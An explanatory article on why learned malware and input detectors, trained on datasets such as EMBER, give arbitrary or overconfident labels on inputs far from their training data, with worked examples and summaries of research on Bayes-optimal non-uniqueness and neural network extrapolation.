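# How learned detectors behave on inputs far from their training data

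## What is a learned detector, and when is an input far from its training data?

A learned detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark inputs as malicious or benign. Antivirus products run such classifiers on programs, mail providers run them on incoming messages, and companies that offer language models run them on prompts. Learned detectors supplement signatures, an older method in which an analyst takes apart a known piece of malware (malicious software) and writes down a pattern that identifies it. Signatures are tedious to produce, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, and an attacker can evade one by encrypting or repacking the file. A learned detector generalises from its examples, so it can catch malware that no analyst has examined. It also labels every input it receives, including inputs that resemble none of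 those examples.

### From bytes to a label

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is an open dataset of features extracted from 1.1 million Windows programs. The paper lists the features of one 33,334-byte file as an example. A Windows program starts with headers that the operating system uses to load it, followed by sections of code and data. The extraction software reads these parts and finds that the file imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, has no digital signature, and has a 3,584-byte code section with an entropy of 6.37. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, up to a maximum of 8, and compressed or encrypted code comes close to 8. Other features can be computed without knowing the file format, such as the number of zero bytes (3,818) and the number of runs of printable text (170, none of which includes a web address).

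A classifier needs a list of numbers whose length is the same for every file. The count of zero bytes becomes a fraction, 3,818 / 33,334, or about 0.115. There is no limit to how many function names can exist, so the software hashes each name into one of 1,024 bins, and two unrelated names can land in the same bin. The result is a vector of 2,351 numbers, which is one point in a 2,351-dimensional feature space. Information that the vector leaves out, such as the order of neighbouring instructions, cannot affect the label.

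Anderson and Roth then fit 100 decision trees to the labelled vectors. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on single numbers ("is the file larger than this?") that ends in a value, and the values from all the trees combine into a score between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a label. In symbols, with z for the file, φ for feature extraction, g for the score and τ for the threshold:

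x = φ(z), and the label is "malicious" if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise "benign".

People rarely label training files by inspecting each one. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled the files in *EMBER2024*, the successor dataset, using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded files that met neither criterion. In such a dataset, "malicious" therefore means that several antivirus products flagged the file, which is a good but imperfect proxy for whether it is harmful.

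### The distribution behind the examples

Statistical learning theory treats the training examples as independent draws from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that the next input has features x and true label y. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress that the standard setting assumes the distribution is fixed and unknown to the learner.

As a toy example, suppose a detector uses only two features of a program, the kind of signature it carries and whether its code is packed (compressed, so that it unpacks itself when run). A self-signed program is one that only its maker vouches for, with no outside authority. Suppose also that every 1,000 programs that reach a company divide as follows (the numbers are invented).

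| Signature | Packed | Benign | Malicious | Share malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 620 | 10 | 0.02 |
| None | No | 170 | 110 | 0.39 |
| None | Yes | 9 | 78 | 0.90 |
| Self-signed | No | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary or self-signed | Yes | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives p(x, y), so an unsigned, packed, malicious program has probability 0.078. Adding across a row gives p(x), the probability of those features under either label, which is 0.087 for unsigned packed programs. The last column is p(malicious | x), the chance that a program with those features is malicious. The first four rows make up the support of the distribution, the part of feature space with nonzero probability. With continuous features, p(x) becomes a density, which is probability per unit of space. If 2 percent of files are between 30,000 and 40,000 bytes long, the average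 density in that range is 0.02 / 10,000, or two millionths per byte.

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected error is the average of this loss over inputs drawn from a given distribution. The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest expected error because it picks the more likely label for each input x. In the table, it labels unsigned packed programs and self-signed ones malicious and the rest benign. It misses 120 malicious programs and wrongly flags 10 benign ones. Its expected error is therefore 130 in 1,000, or 13 percent, which is the lowest possible for a detector that uses only these two features.

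Security teams usually care about the two kinds of error separately. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 10 of 800, or 1.25 percent. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that it flags, here 80 of 200, or 40 percent. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. If the score equals the last column of the table and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the detector also flags unsigned unpacked programs, which raises the detection rate to 95 percent, the false-positive rate to 22.5 percent and the expected error to 19 percent. Real products instead accept a lower detection rate to keep false positives rare. Anderson and Roth's example threshold of 0.871 keeps the false-positive rate under 0.1 percent, with a detection rate of about 93 percent.

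A real learner has a finite sample instead of such a table, and training adjusts the model until its average loss on that sample is low. The sample also reflects its collectors' choices. Joyce and colleagues, for example, took equal numbers of benign and malicious files each week, a mixture that no ordinary office computer receives. An expected error is always defined for a particular distribution and may differ on another.

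### Ambiguous, rare, outside the support, or relabelled

A detector can go wrong on an input for several reasons that people often run together under "the model is uncertain".

Unsigned unpacked programs are ambiguous. They make up 280 of every 1,000 programs, so the detector has plenty of examples, but 39 percent are malicious and the two features cannot distinguish those from the rest. Such inputs lie near the decision boundary, the line in feature space where the score crosses the threshold. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60 percent of people 1.70 metres tall were male, the best guess at that height would still be wrong 40 percent of the time. More examples of the same sort do not help, but another feature might. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) add in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the fault sometimes lies in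 the model, because a straight boundary cannot follow a curved one, however much data there is.

Self-signed unpacked programs are rare. They are inside the support and have a definite best label, yet only three in 1,000 programs belong to this group. In a training set of 200 files, the chance of not meeting even one is 0.997 to the power of 200, or about 55 percent. Real collections have the same long tail. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families, groups of related malicious programs, and 3,124 of those families had five files or fewer in a dataset of over three million. (A rare family is not always rare in feature space, since its files may look like those of a common one.)

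Packed programs with a signature lie outside the support, so collecting more data in the same way will never produce one. The real datasets have such gaps because of how they were collected. Joyce and colleagues excluded files larger than 100 megabytes, and file size is one of their features, so a 150-megabyte installer lies outside the distribution they sampled. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe the score as relatively unconstrained by the training objective where p(x) is close to zero, for reasons the next section explains.

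Nobody can tell a rare input from an impossible one using the training set alone. More than half of all samples of 200 contain no self-signed programs and no signed packed programs. The term "blind spot" therefore covers both rare and impossible inputs, and means a region of feature space with little or no training data. An unfamiliar input is one that falls in a blind spot, whether it is benign or malicious.

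The remaining problem is that the correct label for familiar inputs can change. Suppose that a year later unsigned packed programs are still 87 in every 1,000, but 60 of the 87 are now benign, because a games publisher has begun to pack its installers and the police have shut down a large criminal group. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses the term real concept drift for a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays fixed, and virtual drift for the reverse. After real drift, a detector can give a confident but wrong score even where its training data is densest, and nothing in the input indicates the error.

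Correcting a file's label does not change the file itself. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 files that no antivirus product flagged at first but at least five flagged later. These files had been harmful all along.

The literature on classifiers that may decline to answer groups these cases a little differently. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) puts overlapping classes and labelling errors under "ambiguity", and rare inputs and distribution shift under "novelty", the region with little or no training data. This is only partly right for shift, because a change in p(x) can move inputs into that region, but a change in p(y | x) alone leaves the input distribution unchanged.

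### Far in which space?

Whether an input is far from the training data depends on the features used to compare them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of images that differ little from the others in their pixels but a great deal in a neural network's internal representation.

Drebin, an Android malware detector that Li and colleagues use as an example, reduces an app to a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages and whether it calls the function that reads the device's identity. Two apps by different developers, one a year old and one finished this morning, can have identical lists. If the older app is in the training data, the newer one is at distance zero from that data in Drebin's representation, even though a person would call it new.

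The reverse happens with detectors that work on raw bytes, such as MalConv, a neural network that takes in up to about two megabytes of a program. Compiling the same source code with a different compiler changes the bytes throughout, even though the program does the same thing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this by withholding from training the benign programs made with Microsoft's widely used build tools. Any Windows user has used such programs, but the byte-level detector had no benign examples of them.

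Even after the features are chosen, the distance between two files depends on how each feature is scaled. In the straight-line distance between two EMBER-style vectors, a 10,000-byte difference in file length contributes 10,000, while two completely different byte histograms, written as fractions, contribute at most the square root of 2. Without rescaling, "far" will mostly mean "of a different size". Rescaling doesn't affect a decision tree, because the tree only compares each number with a cut-off. The phrase "far from the training data" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given feature space and, usually, a given measure of distance.

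### Unusual and malicious are different properties

How unusual an input is depends on p(x), and how likely it is to be malicious depends on p(malicious | x). Neither determines the other. Much malware is of a common kind. Joyce and colleagues found that 12 families made up 34 percent of the malicious files in their training and test sets. An accounting tool that a company wrote for its own use may be harmless yet unlike anything in the same dataset.

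Some security systems, called anomaly detectors, do treat unusual activity as suspect. They learn only what benign activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. This lets them detect new kinds of attack, but it also causes false alarms when harmless activity is new. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, studied such systems on the logs of company computers and traced their false alarms to benign activities that were sparse, unknown, or changed in meaning. These categories are close to the rare, unseen and relabelled inputs described above. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), on anomalies in security logs, points out that anomaly detectors can also miss suspicious behaviour when it causes too small a statistical change.

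A two-class detector can output only "malicious" or "benign", so it cannot report that an input is unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues count always returning a prediction as a drawback of ordinary classifiers. A middling score can reflect plentiful but mixed evidence, as with the 0.39 in the table, which belongs to the second most common kind of program. The training data contains no signed packed programs, so the share of them that is malicious is zero divided by zero, but the trained model will still give them a score, which may be 0.5, 0.01 or 0.99.

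A detector can label an unfamiliar malicious input "benign" and let it pass. It can also label an unfamiliar benign input "malicious" and block a harmless update, a developer's new build or an honest but oddly worded prompt. Benign inputs mostly end up far from the training data by accident, as software and habits change. Malicious inputs can too, but an attacker who can alter an input may also move it there on purpose.

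## Why can a region without training data be labelled either way?

A learning algorithm searches for a detector with a low average loss, where each kind of input is weighted by how often it occurs. Inputs that never occur have zero weight, so the detector can label them either way without changing the average. Rare inputs have a small weight, so mislabelling them raises the average only slightly.

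### Expected error as a weighted sum

Let f(x) be the label that a detector f gives to an input with features x. If that label is "malicious", it is wrong with probability p(benign | x). If it is "benign", it is wrong with probability p(malicious | x). Write r(x) for whichever of the two applies. The expected error is the average of r(x) over the input distribution:

E(f) = ∫ r(x) p(x) dx.

With finitely many kinds of input, as in the table of signatures and packing, the integral is just a sum over the rows.

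Flipping every label that the detector gives inside a region A of feature space changes r(x) to 1 − r(x) there and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. These two values differ by at most 1, so the expected error changes by at most the integral of p(x) over A, which is P(A), the probability that an input falls in A. If P(A) is zero, the expected error stays the same.

Self-signed unpacked programs in the toy table have a probability of 0.003, so relabelling them can change the expected error by at most 0.3 percentage points. Relabelling them as benign raises the error from 13.0 to 13.1 percent, because the detector then misses two malicious programs instead of wrongly flagging one benign program. Packed programs with a signature have a probability of zero, so the expected error is 13.0 percent whichever label they get.

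The Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore not unique. Two combinations of features, packed with an ordinary signature and packed with a self-signed one, never occur in the table. Each can take either label without changing the expected error, so four different classifiers reach the minimum of 13 percent. The number of optimal classifiers grows quickly with more features. Fifty yes-or-no features have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. If a billion of these occurred in practice, they would make up less than a millionth of the total, and every labelling of the rest would have the same expected error.

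*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) spells out the convention that still lets mathematicians speak of "the" Bayes classifier. Two classifiers are equivalent if they differ only on a set of inputs with zero probability, and the Bayes classifier is unique if all classifiers with the lowest error are equivalent. Under this convention, only ties can make it non-unique, that is, inputs for which p(malicious | x) is exactly one half. The zero-probability set is often only a thin boundary between two classes, and *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) notes that the classifier remains optimal whichever class such a boundary is assigned to. The proof above does not depend on the size of A, so a zero-probability region that covers almost all of feature space can also be labelled either way.

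Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) built a detector for malicious files in Flash, a format once common for web animations and games. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, they write that where there is no evidence of data, an optimal classifier can choose either label "with no impact on the classification error". They consider this the underlying reason for blind-spot evasion, in which a malicious input far from all training data escapes detection.

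Biggio and colleagues had already made a looser version of this point in 2013, remarking that the score is relatively unconstrained where p(x) is close to zero. For many detectors, the score effectively estimates how likely an input with features x is to be malicious and does not measure how common such inputs are. A small training set makes the problem worse because it provides little evidence in regions where p(x) is low.

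Wrong labels in a region A can add at most P(A), the density added up over the region, to a detector's error rate. If the region is large, P(A) can be substantial even when the density is close to zero everywhere in it. In the earlier example of file lengths, a density of only two millionths per byte still added up to 2 percent of all files, so mislabelling all of them would add 2 percentage points to the error rate.

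Most learners do not minimise the zero-one loss directly. They use a smoother substitute such as the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Regions with zero probability still have no effect on the average loss. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching language models new tasks without damaging their old abilities, makes the general point that an objective that averages a per-input loss over a distribution is unaffected by the model's outputs outside the support of that distribution. Rare regions, however, can add more to the average under the log loss. If a model gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the log loss is 13.8, so a region with a probability of 0.0003 can add 0.004 to the average. Under the zero-one loss it could add at most 0.0003. The log loss therefore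 penalises confident mistakes on rare inputs more heavily, but this affects training only if some of those inputs are in the training set.

### Two perfect rules on a line

The consequences are easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose benign inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, malicious inputs are uniformly distributed between 2 and 3, and each class makes up half of the total. Consider two detectors:

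- The threshold rule labels an input malicious if x is at least 1.5.
- The interval rule labels an input malicious only if x is between 2 and 3.

The threshold rule and the interval rule both have an expected error of zero, so they are both Bayes-optimal. They disagree between 1.5 and 2 and above 3. At x = 10, for example, the threshold rule gives "malicious" and the interval rule gives "benign". No sample from this distribution, however large, contains an input on which they differ.

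Now let the inputs move while the two rules stay as they are.

| Benign inputs | Malicious inputs | Error of threshold rule | Error of interval rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 2 and 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Between 0 and 1 | All at 10 | 0% | 50% |
| All at 10 | Between 2 and 3 | 50% | 0% |
| Between 0 and 1 | All at −10 | 50% | 50% |

When all malicious inputs move to 10, the interval rule's detection rate falls from 100 percent to zero, and its expected error is 50 percent because malicious inputs are half of the total. The threshold rule still detects all of them. But if the benign inputs move to 10 instead, perhaps because a popular program has a new version, the threshold rule flags all of them and the interval rule makes no mistakes. Which rule is better depends on which inputs move, and the original distribution contains no information about that.

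Short moves can be enough. Frank studies an adversary who can shift every input by up to a fixed distance, and shows that classifiers which are equivalent under the usual convention can have different error rates against this adversary. In the example of the two rules on the line, if shifts can be up to 0.1, malicious inputs below 2.1 can drop under 2 and those above 2.9 can rise past 3. These are a fifth of the malicious inputs, so the interval rule's error rises from zero to 10 percent. The threshold rule still makes no errors, because its boundary is 0.5 away from both classes. Frank therefore proposes a different definition of uniqueness for the adversarial setting.

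### Rare regions and held-out tests

In practice, a learner has only a finite sample from p. The training error is an average over that sample, so the same argument applies with the share of training examples in A in place of P(A). If no training example falls in A, relabelling A does not change the training error, even when A has positive probability.

As with the self-signed programs, n independent draws all miss a region of probability q with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, this is about 5 percent. A feature space can contain many regions this rare. A hundred separate ones would together hold 3 percent of all inputs, and a sample of 10,000 would miss about five of them on average. With 23,000 examples, the chance of missing a given region falls to about one in a thousand. But if q is zero, a sample of any size will miss the region.

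Developers usually check a detector on a held-out test set, which is collected data they keep out of training. This is a sound way to find out whether the detector has merely memorised its examples. The error on the test set is a good estimate of the expected error if new data comes from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls crucial.

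But the expected error doesn't depend on labels in regions of zero probability, so even a perfect measurement of it would give no information about those labels. On the line, the threshold rule and the interval rule both score 100 percent on every held-out test. Errors in rare regions are only slightly easier to detect. A test set of 2,000 has a 55 percent chance of containing no example from a region with a probability of 0.0003. If it contains one and the detector gets it wrong, the measured error rises by 0.05 percentage points, which few people would notice. Splitting the data differently, or rotating which part serves as the test set, does not help, since a region missing from the whole collection is missing from every part of it. A test set from another source can expose the difference between two rules, but only where that source has inputs.

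Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove that this problem affects every learner. Their setting has infinitely many possible inputs, each with one correct label, and at least three candidate rules for what the correct labels are. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There are only two labels, so on any given input at least two of three rules must agree. Some pair of rules therefore agrees on infinitely many inputs.
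2. Let the training distribution cover only inputs on which this pair agrees. The learner then receives the same examples whichever of the two rules is true.
3. The two rules differ somewhere, and there the learner's answer can match only one of them. If later inputs can come from anywhere, its error exceeds some fixed level with probability at least one half for at least one of the two rules, regardless of the sample size.

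(A detector that may decline to answer has a third option, which this argument leaves out.)

They also prove that if the training distribution gives every input a nonzero probability and the number of candidate rules is finite, a large enough sample brings the error as low as desired, even on a different distribution. So the obstacle is that the training distribution gives some inputs zero probability. Even a distribution that covers infinitely many inputs can leave out the ones that matter.

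### What can settle a label without data

The proof shows that either label satisfies the error criterion in a region of zero probability. It does not show that a trained detector's label there is random, or that it is wrong half of the time. The same program trained on the same data will often give the same label at x = 10 every time. According to Ben-Kish and colleagues, that label could depend on the set of models the learner can choose from, the estimation procedure, and the optimiser with its regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler models, such as those with small weights). How these factors affect real models is an empirical question.

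If the set of allowed models is restricted enough, fitting the training data can fix the labels far from it too. Suppose the learner may choose only a single cut-off, with one label on each side. To fit the data on the line, the cut-off has to lie between 1 and 2, with the malicious side on the right. Every such rule labels 10 malicious and −10 benign. The interval rule is excluded because it needs a second cut-off to return to "benign" above 3. Ben-Kish and colleagues use almost the same example to show the danger. On a line from −10 to 10, every cut-off that perfectly separates their two groups also assigns the whole empty stretch from −10 to 0 to the same group as the data between 0 and 1.

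Linear rules in higher dimensions cannot curve back either, so the same thing happens with them, but only in directions in which the training data vary. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, construct a case where the data do not vary in some direction. In a two-dimensional version, the first feature, x₁, runs from −1 to 1, with benign files below zero and malicious files above, and the second feature, x₂, is zero in every file collected. One linear rule flags a file if x₁ > 0, another if x₁ − 9x₂ > 0. They agree on all the data because x₂ is always zero. If the second feature of a malicious file at (0.5, 0) is raised to 0.1, the first rule still flags the file, but the second labels it benign. Every malicious file in the data is less than 0.12 away from a point that the second rule labels benign. Linearity alone therefore does not determine the label, and a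 detector with thousands of features may well have some that hardly vary in its training set.

Even when the model class determines the label, the label can be wrong. The cut-off learner labels 10 malicious because it has no other way to fit the data, and it would do the same if everything at 10 were harmless. Justifying the label requires a reason to think that the true rule has the same restricted form.

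Knowledge of what a feature measures and how it relates to harm can sometimes justify a label in a region without training data. Suppose x is the number of a user's documents, in thousands, that a program encrypts in its first minute. Ransomware encrypts documents to demand payment for the key, and some backup tools also encrypt documents, but fewer of them. A program that encrypts 10,000 documents is unlikely to be more innocent than one that encrypts 2,500, so "malicious" is a sensible label at x = 10 even though no training example is close to it. If x is the file size in megabytes instead, the training data can be exactly the same, but there is no comparable reason to think that very large files are malicious.

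In some cases, an assumption of this kind is strong enough to give a guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite a bound by Chen, Ma and Li for finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and store only which of q internal states they are in. If such a machine can compute the true rule, the correct labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 (18 symbols for ten states) determine the labels of all longer strings. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) deals with extremely large inputs. It restricts the possible distributions and fits a classifier to only the largest training examples, using their direction but not their magnitude. Under those restrictions, the classifier can come close to the lowest possible error in extreme regions.

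Neither guarantee carries over to malware without further argument. Nobody has shown that harmfulness is a ten-state property of a file, and attackers may not follow the assumed distributions. Yang and colleagues also show that a small set of candidate rules isn't enough by itself. For any set of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs, and any number of training inputs, there is some choice of those inputs from which no learner can always identify the true rule. A guarantee therefore also needs an assumption about how the training inputs relate to the inputs outside the training data.

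### Does every gap matter?

A wrong label in a region without training data does no harm if no meaningful input can fall there. Petersen and Zech make this precise with a ground-truth classifier, which represents how a person would label an input and is separate from the data distribution. It assigns each input to one of two classes or marks it as nonrelevant. In their example, the classes are pandas and wombats, and an image of pure noise is nonrelevant. A distribution exhausts the domain if every possible input is either in its support or nonrelevant.

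The ground-truth classifier also answers a possible objection to calling any label outside the support "wrong". The probability p(malicious | x) is undefined there, so there is nothing in the distribution for the label to contradict. But whether a particular program steals passwords does not depend on how often programs like it occur. (Features can complicate this, since a harmful program and a harmless one may have the same x.)

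Petersen and Zech then ask when adversarial examples can exist. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one and has the same true class, but gets the wrong label. They also assume there are no ties.

| | Data exhaust the domain | Data do not exhaust the domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | No adversarial examples | Possible outside the support |
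| Any other classifier | Possible inside the support | Possible inside and outside the support |

If the training data cover the whole domain, a Bayes-optimal classifier is right on every input that matters, and it does no harm that the classifier can label other inputs either way. On the line, this would be true if no working program could have a value of x outside the two intervals. The threshold rule and the interval rule would then work equally well in practice.

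For software, some of the gaps don't matter, because most random strings of bytes are not programs that any computer can run, and either label is fine for them. But someone can pack a program and then sign it, even though the toy distribution contains no such program, and the result can be harmful or harmless. A 150-megabyte installer also runs, although the rules for collecting *EMBER2024* excluded it. In both cases, a detector can be Bayes-optimal on the distribution its developers sampled and still be wrong about working programs.

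## How do trained models label inputs far from their data?

When the training objective does not determine an input's label, the detector's score for that input depends on the detector's architecture (the form of its formula), the random weights from which training started, any regularisation that shrank those weights, and the mix of labels in the training set.

### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

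A neural network computes its output through layers of units. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so its output is an affine function of the input, which is a straight line for one feature and a flat plane for two. Each switch changes the slope. A ReLU network therefore divides feature space into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies one affine function in each.

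Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study ReLU classifiers that compute one score per class. A softmax function turns the scores into confidences by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Their theorem states that in almost every direction from the origin, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as the input moves outwards. The proof goes roughly as follows:

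1. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region therefore never returns to it.
2. There are finitely many regions, so the ray changes region finitely many times and then stays in one for good.
3. In that last region, every class score is an affine function of the distance along the ray. The class with the steepest slope gains on all the others in proportion to the distance.
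4. The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 1 as its lead grows without limit.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues call very weak.

With two classes, the confidence in one class is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is its score minus the other's. Suppose the malicious score exceeds the benign one by 0.5x + 0.1 in the last region. At x = 2 the gap is 1.1 and the confidence is 0.75. At x = 20 the gap is 10.1 and the confidence is 0.99996, although the detector may have had no training data near 20. If the slope were −0.5 instead, the detector would be almost certain at x = 20 that the input is benign. The theorem does not determine which class gets the high confidence, or whether that class is correct.

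To test the prediction, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until a trained network reached 99.9 percent confidence. For networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and house numbers (SVHN), the median factors were 1.5, 8.1, and 28.1, respectively. Training designed to lower confidence far from the data did not remove the effect for every dataset.

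The theorem covers only piecewise affine networks, and networks with other activation functions (the functions inside the hidden units) extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost exactly in that range. Beyond it, the ReLU network continued along its last slope, close to the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models, kept growing in both directions. Another GELU network fitted to the same curve returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

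Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can learn |x| from data around zero and then predict it almost perfectly at any distance, because |x|, like the network, is piecewise affine.

### Scores that level off

A radial-basis network scores an input by its distance from the training points. Each training point adds to a class's score an amount proportional to e^(−γr²), where r is the distance to that point and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the training points, every class score is close to zero, so the confidences approach an even split. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is far enough. With K classes, every confidence is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

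r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)).

Here α is the largest difference between two classes' weights, summed over the training points. With γ = 1, α = 10, two classes and ε = 0.01, ln(1.02) is about 0.0198. Dividing 10 by this gives 505, whose natural logarithm is 6.22, so r must be at least √6.22, or about 2.5. Beyond that distance, the confidences for both classes lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Doubling α increases the distance only to 2.6.

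A score of 0.5 reflects a lack of evidence, but an input with that score is classified as benign at the threshold of 0.871 in Anderson and Roth's example. A radial-basis detector with that threshold would pass every input far from its training data, whether harmful or harmless.

A decision tree's score levels off as a feature increases because the tree has a limited number of cut-offs. If the highest cut-off for file size is 80 megabytes, files of 81 megabytes and 81 gigabytes fall on the same side of every size cut-off, so they get the same score if their other features match. Increasing a feature without limit therefore cannot push a tree ensemble's score to 1, but the score may level off at a value as extreme as 0.99 or 0.01.

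Many neural networks contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that this keeps the class scores bounded, so the confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from the training data, does not guarantee such a bound. Bounded scores can still produce very high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.99995.

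Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks that predict a number. They prove that without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit far from the data, while a single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. But this guarantee relies on training by gradient descent from random initial weights. They also show that a normalised network can have weights that achieve the lowest possible training loss and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

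In another experiment, ordinary networks and a tree ensemble learned to predict a structural measurement from data on small proteins, then were tested on larger ones. On held-out small proteins, the tree ensemble and the networks with and without layer normalisation performed almost equally, explaining between 58 and 61 percent of the variance. But on the larger proteins, the normalised networks explained 50 percent, the plain network 31 percent and the tree ensemble 27 percent.

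### Weights that training never changes

In Petersen and Zech's example of two linear rules, the second feature is zero in every file collected, so the data cannot determine its weight. In a neural network, gradient descent changes each first-layer weight by an amount proportional to the feature it multiplies, so the weight on a feature that is always zero keeps the random value it had before training.

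*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this to data that lie on a flat subspace of feature space. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer in which only the first-layer weights are trained. Suppose the data do not vary in ℓ of the d directions, and k of the m hidden units are active at some input. With high probability, the output then has a slope of at least √(kℓ / 2md) in the directions where the data do not vary. If half of the units are active and the data do not vary in half of the directions, this bound is 0.35.

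That slope is steep relative to the size of typical inputs. An input with 10,000 features of size around 1 has a length of about 100, while the network's output stays small for the training points closest to the boundary. A move that is short relative to the input can therefore change the label without bringing the input closer to the other class. Melamed and colleagues prove that, if enough directions are missing from the data and some conditions hold on which hidden units are active, moving along a single direction can change the label of every input on the subspace.

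The initial weights and the regularisation determine how strong this effect is. Smaller random initial weights reduce the slope proportionally. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplies each unused weight by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, an unused weight keeps its initial value, but with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 100,000 steps reduce it to 0.7 percent of that value.

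The proofs require data with exactly no variation in the missing directions. Real data usually vary a little in every direction. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90 percent of the variance, and the rest account for the other 10 percent. But some security features do not vary at all in the training data. An Android permission that did not exist when developers collected their training apps is "no" for every one of them. A neural network with an input for this permission will respond to it according to a random weight, perhaps one that regularisation has shrunk. A decision tree will ignore it, because a tree cannot split the training data on a feature that never varies.

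Something similar can happen in the last layers of a network. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, study image classifiers that learn one task after another. Late in training, the internal features of each class cluster around their mean, and the weights of the final layer align with these means. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that training then changes features only within the subspace that the means span. If the average features of another class lie outside this subspace, training leaves them unchanged, or shrinks them exponentially towards zero if it uses weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation). Individual inputs of that class can still scatter around the average.

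### Drift towards a constant answer

When an input produces only weak features in the last layers, the network's biases largely determine the output. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this often happens with inputs far from the training data, and that the output then approaches the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would minimize average training loss if the model had to ignore its input. Under log loss, this prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

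They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The test inputs differed from the training data in various ways:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise and other corruptions
- sketches and artistic renditions of objects from ImageNet, a large photograph collection
- clip art and other styles in place of product photographs (OfficeHome)
- new subtypes of familiar animals, and of familiar objects (two datasets)
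- skin images of patients from other countries
- blurred faces
- Amazon reviews by other users

To measure how far a test set was from the training set, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell inputs from the two sets apart, then averaged the probability it gave to the correct answer on the test set. A value of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As this value rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution. The pattern also appeared with two other loss functions. One of these trained networks to predict a variance as well as a mean, and the predicted variance grew for inputs further from the training data, so the drift is not simply all outputs shrinking to zero.

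The measure of strangeness describes whole test sets, not single inputs. Kang and colleagues note that a subset of the training data whose examples share one feature could also score high, even though the network handles it well. For the reviews, they kept only test examples that the model had misclassified, so that dataset is weaker evidence of a general pattern.

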